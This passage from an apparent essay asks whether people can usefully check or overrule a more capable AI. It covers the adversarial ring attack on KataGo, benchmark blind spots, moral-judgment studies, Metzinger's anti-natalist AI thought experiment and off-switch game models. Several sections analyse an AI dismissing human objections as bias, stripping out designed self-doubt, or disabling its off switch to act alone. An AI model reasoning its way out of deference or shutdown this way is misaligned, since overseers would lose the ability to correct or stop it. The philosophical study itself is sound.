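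Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo didn't seem to detect the threat until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick, and in 2023 he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked on other superhuman Go programs, so it is a good example of a shared fault.

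KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and building it on a different type of neural network. The defences blocked some of the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variations on the ring.

A mind can be far better than people at a game overall and still make a mistake that a moderate player watching would see coming. It may also keep making the mistake after being told about it. Both points support the premise that superior minds have errors they can't detect themselves.

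But a program, not a person, found this flaw by playing KataGo over and over until something worked. Pelrine then copied its strategy. A successor could run similar attack programs against itself. The ring also rarely comes up unless an opponent tries to create it, so people who only watched KataGo play normal games might have waited a very long time for a chance to object.

### Easy questions that leading models get wrong

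General-purpose AI has blind spots that appear even when no opponent is trying to exploit them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one leading model had got wrong. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

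The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of groups on average. The highest score on this stricter test was 92%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Individual people with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time on the original question from each group. The best models were more accurate on average, even though the questions were chosen for being easy for people. But across 19 types of question, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a correlation of −0.64). Models almost always got logical deduction right, the type people were worst at, but struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

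People make different mistakes from the models, so they can catch errors that a model would repeat if asked again. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time with one try, and at least one of its answers was right 97.9% of the time with four, so asking it again would have corrected almost nothing. Longer reasoning helped little with pictures. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 percentage points on groups of mathematical questions, but by only 3 on visual ones. Other models would not necessarily have caught the errors either. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question but had little trouble with the other three variants.

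If people's errors on such questions are independent of GPT-6.2 Astra's, one person who disagrees with the model will be right about 18% of the time, and two people who separately give the same answer, different from the model's, will be right about 70% of the time. The second figure comfortably passes the test for overruling an AI, even though each person is less accurate than the model.

The calculation overstates people's ability to catch mistakes, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed and dropped any that more than one person in four got wrong. On ordinary questions, the model would make fewer errors and a larger share of the objections would be false alarms. The models are also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, passed 31% of the groups of visual questions, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62%. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions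 between May and July 2026 to defeat the best models of the time, but by November the best model was getting only about one in 45 wrong.

### The end of human help in chess

In chess, people could improve on a superior machine's play for a while, but eventually they no longer could. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov went on to promote a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help, and for years the best teams were stronger than the best programs. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers.

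The amateurs were worse at chess than their programs, but they knew where each program tended to go wrong. They could compare the programs' suggestions, have them analyze a doubtful move more deeply, and steer towards positions that suited them. People in general were also still better at some kinds of long-term planning. This exception to the rule that people add nothing once the AI is stronger lasted for at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

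Then chess programs improved until they had hardly any weaknesses that people could identify. A grandmaster who overrules a leading program today almost always chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may consult any program, nearly every top-level game is a draw.

Chess has fixed rules, and programs can practise against themselves without limit and always find out who won. A successor dealing with the real world couldn't practise that way, so people might go on helping it for longer. But on questions where it does get clear feedback, chess is probably a fair guide to what would happen.

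### Which advantages could last?

Human advantages that come from knowing more or reasoning better are already disappearing. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which, in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. Advantages in seeing and counting have lasted longer, but the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that they are disappearing too.

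However much human and AI minds differ, a larger share of people's objections will be false alarms as the AI's errors become rarer. Consider a person whose objections are right 48% of the time when the AI is wrong on one question in a hundred. If the AI is wrong on one in a thousand, that person's objections are right only about 8% of the time, and at one in ten thousand, less than 1%. To keep their objections equally reliable, people would have to become about ten times less likely to object to a correct answer each time the AI's error rate fell tenfold.

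People can catch the mistakes of an AI that outperforms them only where they hardly ever raise a false alarm. Examples include multiplying two numbers several times over and, perhaps, a moderately skilled Go player seeing that a ring of stones is about to be captured.

A human check on a mind very far above people in ability would therefore have to depend on rare but glaring errors. Such a mind could still make them, since KataGo was far better at Go than Pelrine and still lost its ring of stones. But people could catch an error only if it appeared in a picture, prediction or consequence they understood. They would miss an error in science they couldn't follow until something visibly failed, and by then the successor would probably have noticed too.

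## Is human moral judgment evidence that an AI could not supply itself?

Moral mistakes are harder to discover than factual ones because observation cannot settle moral questions. If a successor runs its bridge through the middle of a village, it can count the families who moved away and the hours that drivers saved, but it cannot measure whether saving those hours was worth the loss of those families from the village.

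Some moral mistakes rest on factual ones. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams compares two anti-Semites who both favour genocide. One believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilization, and the other believes that genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Evidence could refute only the first belief. An AI successor might have all its facts right and still make a mistake of the second kind, and it couldn't measure how often its human advisers' moral objections were right without already knowing which ones were.

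### A benevolent AI decides that people should not exist

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, describes a case that depends on whether to believe the human objection. He imagines a superintelligence that understands everything better than people do, ethics included, and sincerely wants what is best for them. It reasons roughly like this:

1. People want more happiness and less suffering in the world.
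2. Conscious animals, including people, suffer far more than they realise, and almost none of them have lives in which the good outweighs the bad.
3. Suffering matters more than happiness. People half-recognise this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than cheering up someone who is already content.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.

The AI concludes that it would be best if no more such beings came into existence, a view philosophers call anti-natalism. Humanity would stop having children, without killing anyone.

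Metzinger expects that people would immediately declare war on such an AI. But the AI attributes their reaction to an "existence bias" that evolution has given them. They will do almost anything to go on existing, whether or not it is good for them. The AI has no such bias, and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment rather than a prediction, and admits that its premise about how much people suffer may be false. The puzzle is whether the outcry is evidence that the AI is mistaken or a result of the bias the AI has identified.

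Bayes's rule partly answers this question. Suppose 99% of people would reject the AI's conclusion if it were wrong, and 97% would reject it even if it were right, because of existence bias. An objection is then only 1.02 times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right, so it should barely affect the AI's confidence. Because everyone has the same bias, the objections aren't independent, and even billions of them would add little. Agreement would be more informative, because people would be three times as likely to accept the conclusion if it were right (3% against 1%).

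An AI that reasoned this way would ignore nearly everyone who disagreed with it and listen to the few who didn't. That is sensible if its diagnosis is correct, but the 97% figure is the AI's own estimate. If only half of people would reject a correct conclusion, each objection would be about twice as likely if the AI were wrong as if it were right. The AI therefore needs an independent reason to trust its diagnosis before using it to dismiss objections.

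### If moral truths hold for every mind

The strength of the objection also depends on what morality is. According to moral realism, some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, people and their successors would be observing the same thing, and a human verdict could be useful the way a second thermometer is.

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that if realism about value were true, human values would probably be a poor guide to what is valuable. Almost everywhere, people think that survival is good, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Natural selection explains why, since creatures with the opposite values would have run off cliffs, attacked their young and left few descendants. If people had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon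 to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them.

A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, Street argues, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. The realist could reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation that doesn't require moral truths. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not caring for children is right.

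People can also reflect on their values and reject some of them, but Street points out that this always means judging some values by others. If nearly all of our values came from the wrong source, she says, the ones we judge by are contaminated too.

Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Street finds it far-fetched that most human values are mistaken, so she gives up realism instead. Others defend realism, and the dispute is still open. Hofmann, for example, argues in *Evolution and Ethics* that the realist has a plausible account of evolution's role and that Street's argument fails.

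Metzinger's AI uses a narrower version of the argument, aimed only at the desire to go on existing.

### Debunking an AI's values

A similar argument applies to AI. Training gives an AI whatever values earn high scores, and what earns a high score may have as little to do with moral truth as what leaves more descendants. AI can also inherit the results of human evolution in two ways described in *Against Coercion* (2026): it absorbs moral patterns from human data, and its developers deliberately train human values into it.

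Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider how an AI might come to doubt the values it was trained to have. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. An AI might see its training as a similar pill. It would know that people chose its first values, that evolution shaped those people, and that people often influence each other's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth. So even if developers trained it to respect human moral judgment, it might reason its way out of doing so.

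Dale and Saad would rather an AI changed its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because people can correct an overcautious AI later but may not survive a reckless one. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which acts only when most or all members agree. They hope an argument that misleads one member would not mislead the others.

Dale and Saad sketch a test that resembles Metzinger's case. Three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies receive fabricated evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. They then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would save the person. But three copies of one model could easily share a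 fault, and playing different roles may not remove it. Dale and Saad mention a human veto only as a possible extra safeguard.

### Can two unreliable sources correct each other?

Suppose a kitchen has two thermometers. The one by the window reads too low on cold nights, and the one above the stove reads too high at mealtimes. Comparing them would reveal both faults because each still responds to the room's temperature. If neither needle were connected to anything, comparing them would be useless, however differently they were made.

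If moral truth exists and neither evolution nor training has any connection with it, comparing human and AI moral judgments can't show whether either is right. If both have some connection with it, people and AI could help correct each other's errors because their biases differ.

Agreement between minds with separate origins would be evidence of such a connection. Suppose a successor thinks there is a 20% chance that minds like itself can perceive moral truth. It meets an alien mind and asks it a moral question with ten possible answers. They will agree if both can perceive the truth, but only one time in ten if neither can. Agreement therefore raises the chance that they are perceiving the truth from 20% to about 71%.

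Now suppose the successor learned its morals from people and asks them the question instead. It would expect them to agree with it whether or not anyone can perceive moral truth, so their agreement leaves the chance at 20%.

The aliens' agreement might have a common cause too. Creatures that live in groups tend to do better if they return favours, so two species could both come to approve of it even if there were no moral truths. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of moral truths if it were about something that gave neither of them an advantage, such as kindness to animals that can never repay it.

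Disagreement is harder to interpret, but it can help to look at how each side came to its view. Suppose an AI accepts anti-natalism and people reject it. If evolution would have made people want to survive whether or not anti-natalism is true, and nothing in the AI's training pushed it towards anti-natalism, then the AI's view has the more trustworthy origin. But if its training penalised it for every report of suffering and gave it little credit for joy, it would have become an anti-natalist whether or not the view is true, and people might be the only ones to find its conclusion strange.

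### How far people and AI agree today

The moral judgments of today's AI models clearly share a source with people's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate human arguments also learns the values implicit in them. Sometimes the link is more direct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that researchers trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments. Because of that training, Delphi's agreement with people is no evidence that people are right.

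Recent studies find that people and models often agree on moral verdicts but agree less on the reasons behind them. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked people and models to judge 500 short moral cases. Three leading models matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other. But when people and models named the principles that made an everyday act wrong, a person's list and a model's overlapped by 35% on average. Two people's lists overlapped by 42%, and two leading models' lists by 69%.

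In one case, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The models also appealed to promises much less often than people did. The study used only five human judges, all with a broadly Central European background, so other people might have given different reasons.

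In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared how people and five models judged a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet about it. The models broadly shared people's opinion of the doctor's character, but all five judged the doctor who reported the fraud to be keener to help others than the one who kept quiet. People saw no such difference, and were slightly more likely to suspect the whistleblower of wanting to harm a colleague. The study can't show whether people were being perceptive or merely cynical.

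AI models agree with people less on questions that divide people. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum and reworded them, since models train on that forum. When people were nearly unanimous, the models mostly agreed with them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of verdicts calling the behaviour acceptable differed between people and models by 30 percentage points or more. Some of that gap is almost automatic, because the models tended to repeat one verdict, and identical verdicts can't match an even split.

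Models drew on a narrower range of values than people did when giving reasons. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 82% of their mentions, compared with 35% for people's top ten. People may therefore raise considerations that a model would leave out, and may do so on the questions where a second opinion is most useful. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in decisions about who should receive a transplant, where models were close to people in clear cases but far from them in contested ones.

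Measured agreement between AI models and people on moral questions can vary with the model tested and the format of the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), agreement with people's quick judgments on 100 dilemmas ranged from 62% to 88% across models. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

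None of these studies shows who is right when people and models disagree. Asking people to rate the answers wouldn't settle it either. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists, but people can rate advice highly even when it is wrong.

### If each mind has its own values

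Street proposes, as an alternative to realism, that what someone ought to do depends on what they value, or would value after reflection. She imagines people who evolved more like social insects and cared about their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community, and on her view they would not be making a mistake.

If she is right, a successor would learn a lot about people from human moral judgments, but very little about what it should value itself. People could still notice errors in its reasoning, such as two goals that conflict or a plan that would not achieve them.

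Metzinger doesn't believe in moral facts either. His AI tries to find out what is in people's best interest, given their values, so human testimony is much more relevant.

### If the successor wants what is good for people

People know a lot about their own interests, including which pains they would accept for a child or a piece of work and how much they would give up to live another year. If a successor wants to serve those interests, people's objections are evidence of what those interests are.

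Some objections also point to a faulty step in the AI's reasoning. Lukas Gloor observes in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that an assessment based only on happiness and suffering leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning. Someone who says that a painful life was worth living because of what they achieved is naming something the AI's assessment left out. Existence bias might explain why they want to believe this, but the AI would still have to show that achievement doesn't count.

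Gloor also argues that there is no single correct way for an AI to work out what people value. If it infers their values from what they do, it can never find that they are biased, because whatever they choose counts as what they want. If it asks what they would want with better information and more consistent views, it has to choose among many ways of resolving their contradictions. Whether the desire to go on living counts as a value or a bias may therefore depend on choices the AI's makers made beforehand.

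Metzinger's AI seems to trust the human feeling that suffering is urgent but distrust the human desire to live, although evolution explains both. As Street says of pain, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would not have left many descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits the desire to live, it should also discredit the feeling that suffering is urgent, and the AI would then lose one of its premises.

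*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects to a similar double standard in how people treat AI. People tend to believe an AI when it denies having feelings but blame its training when it claims to have them, even though training shaped both answers.

The AI may have some other reason to trust one intuition over the other, which it could explain and people could examine. If they understood the whole argument and still rejected it, that would count heavily against the AI's claim about what they value, since the claim is about them. It would count much less against the claim that they suffer more than they realise, because people can easily be wrong about how much of their lives they spend in pain.

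### Knowing what suffering is like

Perhaps only beings that feel can know what suffering is like, and therefore how bad it is. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people think she would learn something new on first seeing red. A successor that felt nothing might be in Mary's position with regard to pain. (Nobody knows whether a successor would have feelings.)

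Current models show how an AI could learn that feelings matter without knowing when they should. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models learn from their training text to link emotional language with moral verdicts, without reasoning about the emotions themselves. Adding emotional cues reversed up to 20% of judgments about which claims were reasonable, although more capable models were swayed less.

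The usual reply is that people can describe their suffering, and a successor can keep the descriptions. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone learns from patients that the pain is terrible, and treats it accordingly. For most decisions, the doctor needs to know how much patients mind the pain, and can learn that without having felt it. People can even learn things from testimony that they would not learn from ordinary experience. Street mentions patients who say that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before, but it no longer bothers them.

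This reply seems right for experiences that many people have had and described. It is weaker for new experiences, such as the effects of an untried drug or way of life, because someone would have to have them before anyone could describe them.

Metzinger's AI thinks people are wrong about their own suffering, but it can't dismiss all their testimony, because it could learn which brain states are painful only by asking people who were in them. It would have to believe what they say about each moment but disbelieve what they say about their lives as a whole. That position is consistent, but adding up the moments requires deciding how many good hours make up for a bad one, and recordings of the moments don't contain the answer.

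### Who noticed past moral errors?

Even a wise and well-meaning successor could be doing something terrible without knowing it. Williams argues that our own society probably is. He says that nearly every past society had serious moral blind spots, including the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. There are also many ways to go wrong. If we are 95% sure that each of 15 independent practices is not a moral catastrophe, there is only a 46% chance that none of them is.

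By the same calculation, a successor that is justifiably 99.9% sure of each practice would have a 98.5% chance of being right about all 15. But people in the past were very sure of themselves too. Williams also assumes that moral realism is true, so his argument wouldn't persuade a successor that thought its values could not be mistaken.

Williams doesn't investigate who noticed past errors, and his examples suggest different answers. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong long before most slave-owning societies admitted it, and former slaves such as Frederick Douglass argued the case in public. Members of those societies, including many Quakers, also turned against slavery because of their own principles. Foreign armies ended the Holocaust by defeating the Nazis, not by persuading them. Animals can't argue, so any objections to how people treat them have to come from people.

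So a society can sometimes find its own moral errors, but the victims often know first. Under a successor AI, the potential victims would include people, which is a reason to listen to them. But victims are not the only ones who object. Slave-owners complained that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life, and Williams says they were right. Their mistake was to think that these losses outweighed the wrong of slavery. People can know very well what they stand to lose and still misjudge whether the loss is justified.

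But all the outsiders in these examples were human, and Williams thinks that almost every human society has practised oppressive discrimination, needless war and torture. A mind with a different history, perhaps Metzinger's AI, might notice an error that all of humanity has missed.

Williams considers whether a society that fears it is doing wrong should minimise its effect on the world, even by letting itself die out. He rejects the idea, partly because such a society would neglect its duties to help others, and partly because it would never learn enough to do better. He also warns against making decisions that are hard to reverse. In 1861, the US Congress passed a constitutional amendment that would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery, but too few states ratified it. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment,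 because they might have been wrong.

Metzinger's AI might be wrong too. If it persuades people to die out and then discovers a mistake, it can no longer ask them what they valued. If it waits and turns out to have been right, there will have been more suffering in the meantime, but people can still stop having children.

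## Would a superior mind doubt itself enough to defer to people?

Metzinger's AI has a reason to wait only if it takes seriously the chance that it is wrong. The argument for a human check therefore depends on a successor that doubts itself and responds by asking people instead of rechecking its own reasoning. Deferring to people takes more doubt than consulting them, because the successor must think the decision is better left to them.

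### Why a mind can't vouch for itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes. Such an argument is epistemically circular, meaning that it defends a source of beliefs with premises from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* credits the modern term to the philosopher William Alston.

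*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) uses eyesight as its example. Suppose someone sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. We could test their eyesight by collecting many such sightings and counting how many were correct, but we would have to look for ourselves to know which ones were. Asking a third person to look "hardly changes the logic of the situation", because that person uses eyes too. A camera doesn't help either, since somebody has to look at the photograph.

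The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Whenever it reads full, she notes the reading and, relying only on the gauge, also notes that the tank is full. After many such notes she concludes that the gauge has never been wrong, but she would have concluded the same if it were broken.

A successor that uses its own reasoning to test that reasoning is in a similar position to Roxanne, though it can do better than she can. It could notice random faults because they produce contradictions. But a systematic fault, such as a flipped sign, may produce no contradictions, and the successor's copies would share the fault.

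A successor can't work out from any of this how much to doubt itself. Alston thinks that a circular argument can justify trust in eyesight if eyesight is reliable, though it can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts that eyesight is reliable. He later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence.

People can't prove their own reliability without circularity either, and a successor that asked them would still have to use its own reasoning to understand their answers and decide who was right. But if their answers contradicted its own, it would know that at least one side was wrong and have a conflict to explain. It couldn't discover this by consulting only itself if its own judgments always agreed.

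### The professor and the student

In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that people should try to design superintelligent AI to be humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble mind thinks it is right when others disagree, but recognises a significant chance that they are right. His example is a professor who knows far more about Immanuel Kant's philosophy than the undergraduates do and could defeat any of them in an argument, but can still allow that a student may be right about a particular point.

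This attitude seems reasonable for the professor. Listening takes a minute, and the professor can check the student's reading against the text. But the professor doesn't let the class vote on what Kant meant. The example is a much better argument for consulting people than for deferring to them.

The example of the professor and the student may not even show that the professor needs the student. Schwitzgebel suggests that the professor could stay humble by imagining an expert philosopher who disagrees, and that a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees. If imagining a rival is enough, a superintelligence can be humble without any people. The student is useful only for objections the professor would not have imagined.

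Schwitzgebel uses "caution" to mean taking a small step, waiting to see how others react, and sometimes not doing what seems best. He worries about minds that each act as though they decide for the whole world. If 99% of people think a plan is harmful but any one person can carry it out, the remaining 1% may be enough to make it happen. The risk grows quickly with the number of minds that can act alone. If a hundred AIs could each do so, and each had an independent 1% chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 63%.

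That gives each of the hundred a reason to get the others' agreement first, which is what Schwitzgebel means by being multilateral. He would have a successor seek approval from people as well as from AIs of different designs. He also notes that two superintelligences may be unable to predict each other, because the only way to work out what the other will do might be to carry out all of its reasoning. These are good reasons for a successor to be careful around its equals, but weaker reasons to be careful around people, whom it might predict quite easily. A successor with no rivals would not face the problem at all.

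Schwitzgebel also describes a kind of humility that doesn't involve consulting people. A superintelligence influenced by Daoism might value people as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave them alone. A reader replied that this attitude would also allow it to experiment on people or manage them.

Schwitzgebel proposes designing a superior mind to be humble, and doesn't claim that it would become humble by itself. If its makers succeed, a successor might listen to people because that is its character. The argument for a human check has to show that a successor without that character would also benefit from listening.

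### What a lesser judge's verdict adds

Much of the philosophy of expertise asks what ordinary people should do when an expert disagrees with them. Linda Zagzebski's answer, quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Epistemic Authority*, is preemption. If I judge that I will do better by believing what an authority believes, the authority's belief replaces my own reasons rather than being added to them. I would also have accepted the opposite belief if the authority had held it.

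Zagzebski's rule is for the layperson and doesn't cover how the authority should treat the layperson's opinion. But people who followed it with a successor would copy the successor's opinions on principle, so they would have no separate opinion to offer.

Other philosophers think the rule goes too far. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that the rule has problematic results, and *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that we should neither always replace our reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. In a standard example, a doctor who has always given sensible advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority, and can see this without any medical training. People can act as a check on an AI only if they keep enough of their own judgment to notice such errors.

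A superior mind that has already considered people's reasons for a verdict would have to decide whether the verdict itself should count. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006) that it often shouldn't. Suppose two jurors have weighed the same evidence, and one finds the accused guilty. If the other juror treated that verdict as a further reason to convict, that would count the same evidence twice.

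Adam Elga defended the view that we should give an equally good judge's opinion as much weight as our own. If two jurors have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it, neither has grounds for assuming that the other made the mistake. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* bases its argument on this symmetry. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, replied that splitting the difference ignores what the evidence supports. Two people who both reasoned badly could split the difference and count as reasonable, while someone who had reasoned perfectly would have to move toward the view of someone who hadn't. Kelly now counts the other person's opinion as only part of the evidence.

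Most of this debate is about epistemic peers, whom Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, defines as people equally likely to be right on the question. A successor and a person are not peers, but Elga's principle still applies to them. In its general form, you should estimate, before looking into a question, your chance of being right if a given adviser disagreed. If the 70% accurate person disagreed with the 99% accurate AI, the AI would have a 97.7% chance of being right. So on Elga's view the person's disagreement should lower the AI's confidence a little, and on Kelly's original view it need not lower it at all.

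I think Elga's side has the stronger argument here, because a judgment can be evidence about whoever made it as well as about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She learns nothing new about the patient, but she should still be less sure and check her work. A colleague's disagreement could give her the same reason for doubt, but not if she had known for certain beforehand that the colleague would disagree whether or not she was right.

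### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI should let a person overrule it. In their model, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to a human. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, while the robot has only a range of guesses. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, and it moves first. It can:

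1. act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it, which is worth U;
2. announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off;
3. switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Let π(U) be the chance that the human allows an action worth U, and let E stand for the average over the robot's guesses. Waiting is worth E[π(U) × U] on average, because the robot gets U if the human allows the action and zero otherwise. The better of the other two moves is worth E[U] or zero, whichever is greater. So:

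incentive to defer = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the human never errs, and allows the action exactly when U is not negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's incentive to defer is then never below zero, and is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is very confident. If the human allows the action, the robot loses nothing by waiting, and if the human stops it, the robot avoids a mistake. The theorem is a version of the rule that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

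The result holds only if the human's choice is related to U. If the switch went off at random, the robot would never do better by waiting than by choosing the better of its other two moves.

The incentive also shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose its guesses follow a bell curve and the human never errs. Waiting gains the robot about 0.083 standard deviations if its average guess is one standard deviation above zero, but only about 0.0004 if the average is three above. A robot with no doubt gains nothing by waiting, and would defer only to someone who never made mistakes.

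Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show what happens when the human is much less competent. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would probably press a big red button for no good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one. For a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, they derive a formula for the incentive:

incentive to defer = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

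Here μ is the average of the robot's guesses and σ² is their variance. The slope of π measures how much more readily the human allows better actions. The last term is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. Deferring is better for the robot only if its uncertainty, together with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad, makes up for that loss.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, added a stage in which the robot learns what the human wants from a list of choices, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that also kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty won't ask even a perfect human.

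In all of these models the robot wants what the human wants, so the human is an excellent source of information. Many successors might not share people's goals. One that wanted paperclips would gain by waiting only if people knew a relevant fact that it didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows the human's wishes perfectly can lack such a fact, since the human may know that a particular action would end in disaster.

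### How good would people have to be?

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the robot's best move depends only on how likely the action is to be good, how much the robot would gain or lose on average if the action is good or bad, and how often people make the right choice in each case.

Suppose an action is worth +10 if the AI has judged it correctly and −100 if it hasn't, and the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. Now suppose the AI defers to people who make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The result is +10 if they allow a good action, −100 if they allow a bad one, and 0 if they block it. Deferring is therefore worth 9.5 × (1 − e) − 5 × e, or 9.5 − 14.5e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 34%.

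The same calculation gives these results for more reliable AIs:

| Chance that the AI has misjudged | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to people who never err | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.989 | 9.999 | 0.1% |

As the AI's error rate falls, the human error rate it can tolerate soon shrinks in step, as it did with false alarms. Good advice also becomes less valuable. When the AI's error rate is 5%, perfect advisers more than double the value of the decision, but at 0.01% they add about 0.1%.

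People may be better at recognizing good actions than bad ones, or the reverse. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, each good action gains 10, each bad action loses 100, and a vetoed action gains nothing. Without a veto, the average value of its decisions is 8.9. People who veto 70% of bad actions and 30% of good ones would reduce that to 6.6. People who veto 90% of bad actions and 1% of good ones would raise it to 9.7. Slightly more than half of this second group's vetoes would be mistakes, but each mistake loses only 10, while each correct veto prevents a loss of 100. If the AI were wrong only 0.1% of the time, even their vetoes would do slightly more harm than good.

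Higher stakes can make deference worthwhile again. If an AI with a 0.1% chance of misjudging stood to lose 10,000 instead of 100, acting at once would lose slightly more than it gained on average, and deferring would be worthwhile as long as people erred less than half the time. But if the possible loss were a million, the AI would do better to drop the plan than to let people decide, unless they erred less than 1% of the time. A very confident successor might therefore defer to ordinary people on decisions that are too dangerous to make alone but not so dangerous that it should drop the plan.

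Designers could make an AI doubt itself more than the evidence warrants, so that it defers to people more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful. The robot in their simulations performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and exaggerating its uncertainty reduced its performance more when it had more actions to choose from. People might well accept that loss for safety, but a successor that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the extra doubt.

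### When there is nothing left to learn

Instead of deferring to people, a robot could learn from them and then act without them, an option the off-switch game leaves out. In the game, the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

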